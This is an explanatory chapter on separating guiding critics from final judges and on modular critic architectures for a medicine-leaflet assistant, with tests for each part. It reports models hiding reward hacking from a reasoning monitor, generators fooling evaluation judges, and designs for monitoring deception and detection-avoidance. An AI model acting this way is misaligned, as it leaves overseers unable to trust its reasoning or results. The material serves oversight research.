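A critic that reads a model's written reasoning can often catch it taking a shortcut, but penalising the model for what the critic finds can make the critic less effective. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while a second model read its reasoning, and they lowered the reward when the second model found a plan to cheat. The model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

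The model had learned from the penalty to leave the evidence out of its written reasoning, so anyone who relied only on that reasoning would have concluded that it was behaving much better. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A critic that monitors reasoning is more useful if it can flag problems but has no effect on the reward.

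### Keeping the final judge separate

All these cases support the rule that the critic that guides the generator should not also certify the result. Once outputs have been selected for that critic's approval, the approval is very weak evidence that they are right. For example, the leaflet judge from the section on finished outputs catches 80% of wrong replies and flags 10% of right ones. On a hard question, the generator might get 90 of 100 replies wrong. The judge would pass 18 of the wrong replies and 9 of the 10 right ones. A system that keeps generating replies until the judge passes one would therefore send a wrong reply two times out of three.

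A second judge with the same error rates would stop 80% of the wrong replies that the first one passed, if the two judges' mistakes were independent. It would stop fewer if their mistakes were correlated. Even with independent mistakes, nearly a third of the replies the second judge passed would still be wrong, so hard questions also need a pharmacist.

| Check | Who or what does it | What the result may decide | What it must not influence |
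|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The factual-support, warnings and clarity critics | Which reply the system keeps, revises or trains on | The reported error rate |
| Final judgement | A judge from another model family, with the full leaflet | Whether the reply goes to the patient or to a pharmacist | Retries, prompts, training and the choice of version |
| Human sample | Two pharmacists | Whether the developers keep, change or withdraw the system | Training, until a new sample replaces the old one |

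The final judge should be trained on different data from the guiding critics and should assess the whole reply without their rubric. Otherwise it may miss the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found only when they removed the rubric.

The final judge can easily become a guiding critic by accident. This happens if the generator gets another try at a question after the judge rejects its reply, so rejected replies should go to a pharmacist instead. It also happens if developers use the judge's score to choose the best of 20 prompts or training checkpoints, which is a form of best-of-20 selection.

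This makes it hard to decide when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training critic's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They found a signal that needs no judge, which compares the probability the generator assigns to good replies with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap narrows as the generator learns the rubric, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Developers who use the final judge to pick a checkpoint should collect new human labels before reporting how good that checkpoint is.

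A generator can also fool a separate judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the critics used for training, describes generators trained against judges that reason before scoring. The generators' outputs also fooled the supposedly more reliable judge kept for evaluation, and won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons on a version of Arena-Hard. The human sample is the only check in the table that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

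The pharmacists should read a random sample of the replies that patients received, without seeing any critic's score. If they find no serious errors in 300 replies, the developers can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. The pharmacists should also read some replies that the guiding critics scored very highly and some on which the guiding critics and the final judge disagreed, because exploited flaws are most likely to turn up there. Those replies are not typical, so their errors must not be counted in the estimated rate. The developers should repeat both samples whenever they increase n, retrain the generator or change a guiding critic.

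## Testing whether separate critics make the system easier to understand and control

The pharmacists' samples show how often the leaflet assistant gets something wrong, but not why or which part of the system to change. Supporters of separate critics often argue that building a system from parts with known jobs makes both easier to work out, and so makes the system easier to understand and control than a single large model.

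### The case for separate parts

Some AI safety researchers want to build AI systems as role architectures, in which models carry out short, separate tasks with set inputs and a limited range of actions. Some models propose plans, others evaluate them, and people choose among them. Developers then only have to make each model behave acceptably in its role, which is much easier than making it behave well in every situation. The system carries out a plan in small steps and reviews it as results come in, so it can tolerate occasional serious mistakes by its models.

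One objection is that a single very capable model could do everything. Supporters of separate critics reply that the same model can fill all the roles, often only by changing the prompt, so the extra structure takes little extra work. They also want the models to communicate in forms that people can audit, such as ordinary language.

Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* applies the idea to agents. Before an agent acts on a plan, the system calls a fresh copy of a language model that took no part in writing the plan. The system prompts it for ways the plan could fail and, separately, for the plan's worst side effect. Further copies estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and a program averages the estimates. If the danger crosses a threshold, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. Herd argues, mainly on practical grounds, that developers will want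 to check whether plans work anyway, so adding safety questions takes little extra effort, and that a harmful plan would have to get past several copies that didn't write it.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger version called expert orchestration. Independent judges measure, for example, how factually accurate each available model is or how well it handles legal questions, and a router sends each request to the model that best fits the user's priorities. Developers can replace a model they no longer trust. They can also improve one specialist without making another worse, whereas retraining a general model to improve one skill can weaken others. This is a position paper without experiments, and most of its authors work at Martian, a company that builds model routers.

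Quirke and colleagues focus on what models do well rather than how they work internally, which limits transparency. A user would learn that a model has a good record on legal questions, but not why it gave a particular answer. Quirke and colleagues also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which proves that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members are better than chance and decide independently. The independence condition can fail, as it did with Kohli's nine judges, which were far from independent.

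These proposals combine four claims:

- People can read the messages that the parts send one another.
- People can trace a fault to the part that caused it.
- Developers can change one part without retraining the others.
- One part can veto an output.

Reading a system's messages and tracing its faults help people understand it, while changing its parts and vetoing its outputs help them control it. A system can offer one without the other. For example, it may let people veto an output without showing them what went wrong.

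### Do critiques give the real reason for a verdict?

If a critic and a generator communicate only in text, a log of that text contains everything that passed between them. Developers can see, for example, that the missing-warnings critic sent the generator an instruction to mention a doctor. The log doesn't show how the critic produced its verdict, even if it includes the critic's explanation.

A critic that compares two answers can pick the better one half the time by guessing, so it can easily give a right verdict with a bad explanation. Training that rewards only the verdict then reinforces the bad explanation too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *EnGRICH*. They trained critics on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of which came with a human-written critique.

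From the human critiques, a second model learns to list the points that a good critique of a particular pair should make. A third model checks whether the critic makes each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. The critique's score is

2 × correct / (2 × correct + omitted + 2 × wrong)

If a critique makes three of five points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Omitting the incorrect point as well would raise the score to 6/8, or 0.75, so the critic scores higher by leaving a point out than by misstating it. The critic receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right, so a good explanation can't make up for a wrong verdict.

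Li and colleagues then removed the bonus to test its effect. The results below are for critics based on Gemma3-12B. GPT-5.5 scored each critique from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with the human critique's main argument, and a critique counts as unreliable if it scored 0.5 or less.

| Training | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with an unreliable critique | Overlap with human critiques (F1, out of 100) |
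|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus for good critiques | 77.7% | 17.1% | 19.4 |
| Without it | 76.7% | 25.8% | 15.0 |

The two critics gave correct verdicts almost equally often, so developers who checked only the verdicts would hardly have noticed a difference. But without the bonus, a quarter of the correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, and even with it, about one in six did.

Two earlier methods, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, also reward agreement with human reasons, but they reduce that agreement to a single number. In Li and colleagues' tests, their verdict accuracy averaged 66.6% and 67.2% across seven benchmarks, about the same as training on verdicts alone (67.4%), while EnGRICH reached 70.3%. EnGRICH also differs in using its list of points to guide a revision when all the critic's attempts reach the wrong verdict. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it could be trained only on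 the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.

When two frozen models revised their answers, EnGRICH's critiques also helped them improve more than the other methods' critiques did.

None of this shows that a critic's written reasons produced its verdict. A critic could prefer an answer because it is longer, then write a justification that a person would accept. It could also give a good reason that the human reviewer didn't mention, and be scored lower for it.

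In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey models designed to be readable. They apply a stricter standard, under which the readable part must lie on the path to the output, so that changing it changes the output. They also describe designs with a side channel, which lets information reach the output without passing through the readable part.

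Critic-RM scores the answer and the critique together, so it could base the score mostly on the answer. Gong and Chen's critic settles on its verdict before it describes any error, so the description can't be the cause of the verdict. TIPS does better by this standard, since most of its gain from training disappeared when the critic couldn't write out its reasoning first. The reasoning as a whole clearly mattered, but this result doesn't identify which statements in it did.

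### Tracing a fault to one part

Suppose a reply to the patient on warfarin leaves out the advice to speak to a doctor. The log might show that the table of medicines had no match for the brand name the patient used, that the judge wrongly marked the advice as present, or that the system sent the reply even though the judge had rejected it. Each fault needs a different repair, and a single model that wrote and checked the reply internally would leave no such record.

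With token-level steering, developers can calculate how much each critic contributed. In the earlier example, β was 2 and the missing-warnings critic had a weight of 0.75. That critic scored "Speak" 0.8 higher than "Take", so it moved the gap between their logits by 2 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 1.2. The clarity critic scored both words the same and didn't move the gap, so the missing-warnings critic alone made "Speak" more likely than "Take". A single reward model trained on a blend of preferences would have given only the total change.

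That calculation covers one word. If a reply becomes misleading over the course of a hundred words, or because the weights are badly chosen, the problem may not come from any one critic.

Tracing faults also depends on the parts doing the jobs their names suggest. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether neural networks learn to divide work in this way, using artificial tasks with a known ideal division. In the simplest task, each example contains two numbers and the name of a rule. Each rule multiplies the two numbers by its own pair of constants and adds the results. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would handle one rule.

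The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. They compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules
- a modular network that learns from the whole input which modules to use
- a modular network that learns which modules to use from the name of the rule alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assign one module to each rule

The networks with assigned modules usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn from the whole input how to divide the rules among modules beat the single network only slightly. They left some modules almost unused and gave several rules to others, and this imbalance got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing the module from the rule's name alone helped only a little.

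Separately trained critics resemble the networks with assigned modules, because developers give each critic its own data and target. The results of Mittal and colleagues are therefore a reason to train critics separately. If developers train several critics together on a single measure of success, a critic labelled "warnings" may end up partly assessing clarity, and the labels in the log would then be misleading.

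A modular system can also look better organised simply because its parts are smaller. Luthra (2026) studied this in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a language model's internal activity using a few active features out of many. One autoencoder with 1,024 features covered four kinds of prompt. The modular version used a separate 256-feature autoencoder for each kind.

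Luthra first used entropy to measure how strongly the single large autoencoder's features were concentrated in particular kinds of prompt. Lower entropy means more concentration. The large autoencoder scored 3.23, compared with 3.52 when Luthra shuffled the prompt labels, which may be evidence of natural specialisation. However, a single autoencoder with only 256 features scored 2.70, so reducing the size increased concentration without any division into modules.

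The modular version's main advantage was consistency. Prompts of the same kind shared 71.1% of their active features, compared with 55.7% in the large autoencoder. Luthra states in the main text that this gain holds at equal size but, according to the appendix, didn't measure it for the small single autoencoder, so size could explain some of this gain too. The study is weak evidence about modularity in general because it used only 200 prompts and one language model. The leaflet developers should still copy its control by comparing their three critics with one critic that has the same instructions, training data and computing budget.

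### Changing one part without retraining the rest

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of changing a system's priorities while it is in use. In one, a separate critic guides an ordinary generator by greedy search, scoring each possible next step for accuracy or engagement (how well the text holds a student's interest). All scores run from 0 to 1.

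| Task | Critic in use | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | None | 0.685 | 0.513 |
| Maths | Accuracy | 0.763 | 0.472 |
| Maths | Engagement | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Tutoring | None | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| Tutoring | Accuracy | 0.713 | 0.266 |
| Tutoring | Engagement | 0.651 | 0.466 |

Each critic improved the quality it was meant to improve. The accuracy critic also lowered the tutor's engagement score by about a fifth, whereas the engagement critic slightly raised accuracy. Developers couldn't have predicted this difference from the critics' names.

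In a third set of tests, on general questions, the critic for honesty raised truthfulness from 0.190 to 0.338, more than the critic for truthfulness did (0.330). The gap is small, but it suggests that the two critics reward much the same thing. Shen and colleagues measured these qualities with trained reward models, so some of the gains may arise because the guide and the evaluator reward the same features.

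Their other method uses one language model with several output layers on a shared body. Each layer is trained for a different aim, and the system adds up the layers' logits using weights the user can change at any time. Changing the weights had small side effects but also gave only a small range of control. In maths, moving all the weight from accuracy to engagement lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.727 and raised engagement from 0.867 to 0.884.

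In tutoring, equal weights gave an accuracy of 0.689, lower than with either layer alone (0.701 and 0.695). Differences this small could be due to chance, but a mixture's accuracy may not always fall between those of its layers. The layers are also less independent than they look. Shen and colleagues trained them together, and teaching one a new preference could mean retraining the body they all share.

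Combining the two methods reduced the side effects in maths more than in tutoring. When the accuracy critic guided the tutoring model with several output layers, engagement still fell from 0.451 to 0.380.

Separate critics are easier to replace than shared layers, and developers can usually replace one without retraining anything. They still need to test the whole system again, because thresholds and weights chosen for one critic's scores may not suit another's. A change to the generator can also leave a critic with little to contribute, as happened to Caddie's.

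### What a veto controls

A veto works whatever caused the generator's error. If every reply has to pass the dose program, the program will block any dose it recognises as wrong before it reaches a patient, whether the generator misread the leaflet, guessed or copied the number from another medicine. Anthropic's streaming classifiers can likewise stop a harmful reply without explaining why the model began it.

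The veto doesn't show how the generator arrived at replies that pass. Suppose the assistant correctly tells patients to take no more than six tablets a day. It may have taken this limit from the leaflet or from memory of the usual limit for similar painkillers. The dose program passes the reply either way. If the manufacturer lowers the limit to four, a generator that relies on memory will keep writing "six" and the program will reject every reply. The program would still protect patients from the wrong dose, but they would stop getting answers, and the developers would only then discover that the generator hadn't been using the leaflet.

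A critic with a veto can also block only the outputs it checks, so it can't stop an email that an agent sends without passing it through the critic. Even if the critic blocks every bad output, the generator may still fail to produce a good one.

The critic may need controlling too. An online proposal, *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, would put a small, carefully trained AI in charge of all contact between a language model and the outside world.

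In a reply to the proposal, a reader points out that if the language model's actions have effects too complex for people to judge, a small wrapper won't be able to judge them either. Making the wrapper capable enough would move the original problem into the wrapper. The reader still thinks the idea could provide useful extra time.

Developers may also weaken a veto that gets in their way. Herd expects pressure to avoid any review that uses too many resources or rejects too many plans. Most of the leaflet judge's alarms were false, so a team under pressure to answer more patients might raise the alarm threshold until the complaints stopped, a change the system diagram would not show.

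### How joint training blurs the roles

Training one part of a system against another can change what each part does. During such training, Caddie's maths critic began to write whole solutions, and OpenAI's coding model stopped writing down its plans to cheat. In both cases the parts kept their names and their messages stayed readable but no longer meant what the developers had intended.

Models that train together might also develop wording that affects the other model in ways a human reader wouldn't notice. Herd thinks training is more likely to add hidden information to a message than to reverse its visible meaning. He also accepts that models don't always follow the reasoning they write down. To address this, he suggests giving each copy a smaller piece of the problem, so that less of the reasoning is hidden.

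### Partial visibility, and compartments inside the model

Supporters can accept all these limits and still prefer separate critics. Herd describes internal review as one layer among several, and as not reliable enough for an agent to run without supervision. A log that narrows a fault to two of five parts saves work, even if both are opaque. A reviewer that catches some harmful plans is also better than none, as long as people don't relax their other checks because of it.

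A layer adds more when its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. A fresh copy of the same model doesn't have the earlier discussion in its context, but it misses the same kinds of errors, so Herd's suggestion to use several kinds of language model is important to his argument.

Separate critics can evaluate only what the generator writes, so they will miss more if models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, point to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can do complex tasks with little written reasoning and has more control over what it writes than earlier models had. They propose dividing up the inside of the model instead.

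In this design, text first passes through a general section called the commander. A router then sends each token to a general module or to specialist modules for dangerous subjects such as virology and hacking, and a final section combines the results. The commander also contains smaller experts for skills such as deception, long-term planning and avoiding detection. A monitor reads the router's choices rather than the model's words. Heavy use of the virology module might come from a student's homework, but heavy use of it together with the experts for deception and avoiding detection would be a reason to switch off the module, restrict the model's tools or alert a person.

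Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't reliably provide such a signal, because nobody assigns their experts a subject. Watts and Sokol would label the training data and send each example to the matching module, while limiting what the other modules can learn from it. They would never penalise the model for setting off the monitor, since that could teach it to hide the signal. They would also avoid putting the model's refusal training in a single module, where somebody could switch it off.

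Mittal and colleagues' findings support assigning modules their roles rather than hoping that they specialise. But their rules came with perfect labels, which aren't available for deception. Negotiations, detective stories and frauds all involve it.

Watts and Sokol's proposal is only a design so far, without experiments, and they discuss several ways it could fail. Dangerous knowledge could leak into the shared sections, or the model could combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one. Reinforcement learning could gradually move skills out of their compartments. Companies might also reject a design that makes models less capable. A related method for confining knowledge to one part of a model had a penalty of about 6%, and Watts and Sokol hope for something similar.

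The planned experiments would address the main doubts. One removes a specialist module and measures whether the matching skill gets worse while the others remain. Another trains the model to avoid the module and checks whether the skill disappears, as it should, or moves elsewhere in the model.

### Tests for a working system

The same approach works for separate critics. Before each test, the developers write down what they expect to change and what should stay the same. They run saved questions through a test copy of the system, and people who don't know which version produced each reply count the errors.

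Suppose the leaflet developers switch off one critic at a time and run 500 questions through each version. The percentages here are invented.

| Critic removed | Replies with a wrong fact | Replies missing a warning | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Factual support | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Missing warnings | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| Clarity | 2% | 4% | 15% |

Each critic mostly prevents the fault it is named after, but the missing-warnings critic also makes some replies less clear. Without the clarity critic, the rate of missing warnings rose from 3% to 4%. This rise could be due to chance, because a 3% rate measured on 500 questions is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way.

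Removing a critic also removes the retries it caused. To separate the effect of the critic's judgments from the effect of the retries, developers can replace the critic with a program that rejects the same share of replies at random. If removing a critic changes nothing, another critic may be catching the same errors, so developers should remove both before deciding that neither is useful.

One test is to replace a critic and check whether the effect matches the developers' prediction. If the critic only checks final replies and never triggers a retry, the prediction can be exact. For example, if the old and new critics disagree on 40 of 1,000 saved replies, the swap should change what happens to those 40 and no others. If the critic guides the generator, the generator will write different replies after the swap, so the developers have to compare error rates instead. A large drop in quality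 with an equally accurate new critic suggests that the generator, or the settings around it, had adapted to the old one.

One test is to reverse a critic's verdict. If the missing-warnings critic has a veto, changing its "pass" to "fail" should send the reply to a pharmacist. If the patient would still get the reply, the veto isn't connected properly. Changing a critic's written advice tests the generator. If the leaflet gives a limit of six tablets but the altered advice says eight, a generator that writes "eight" is following the critic without checking the leaflet.

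The developers can test the critic's explanations in a similar way. If the explanation for rejecting a reply is that it doesn't mention blood thinners, they add that warning and change nothing else. If the verdict doesn't change to a pass, the explanation left out something else that affected it. They should also add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another copy of the original reply, to check whether the critic passes it just for being longer.

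The developers raise only the weight of the missing-warnings critic, in small steps, and measure all three kinds of error at each step. Missing warnings should become steadily rarer, and any loss of clarity should be gradual. The developers should run each setting more than once because the generator's replies vary by chance. If the results repeatedly jump or reverse between two neighbouring settings, nobody should adjust that weight in live use without testing the new value first.
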